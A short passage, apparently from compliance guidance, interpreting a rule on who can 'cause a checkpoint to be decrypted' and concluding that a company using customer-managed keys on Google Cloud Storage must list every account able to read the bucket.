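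The phrase "cause a checkpoint to be decrypted" includes programs that receive plaintext from a storage service without using the key themselves. A company with a customer-managed key on Google Cloud Storage would therefore have to list every account that can read the bucket, not just the service agent.
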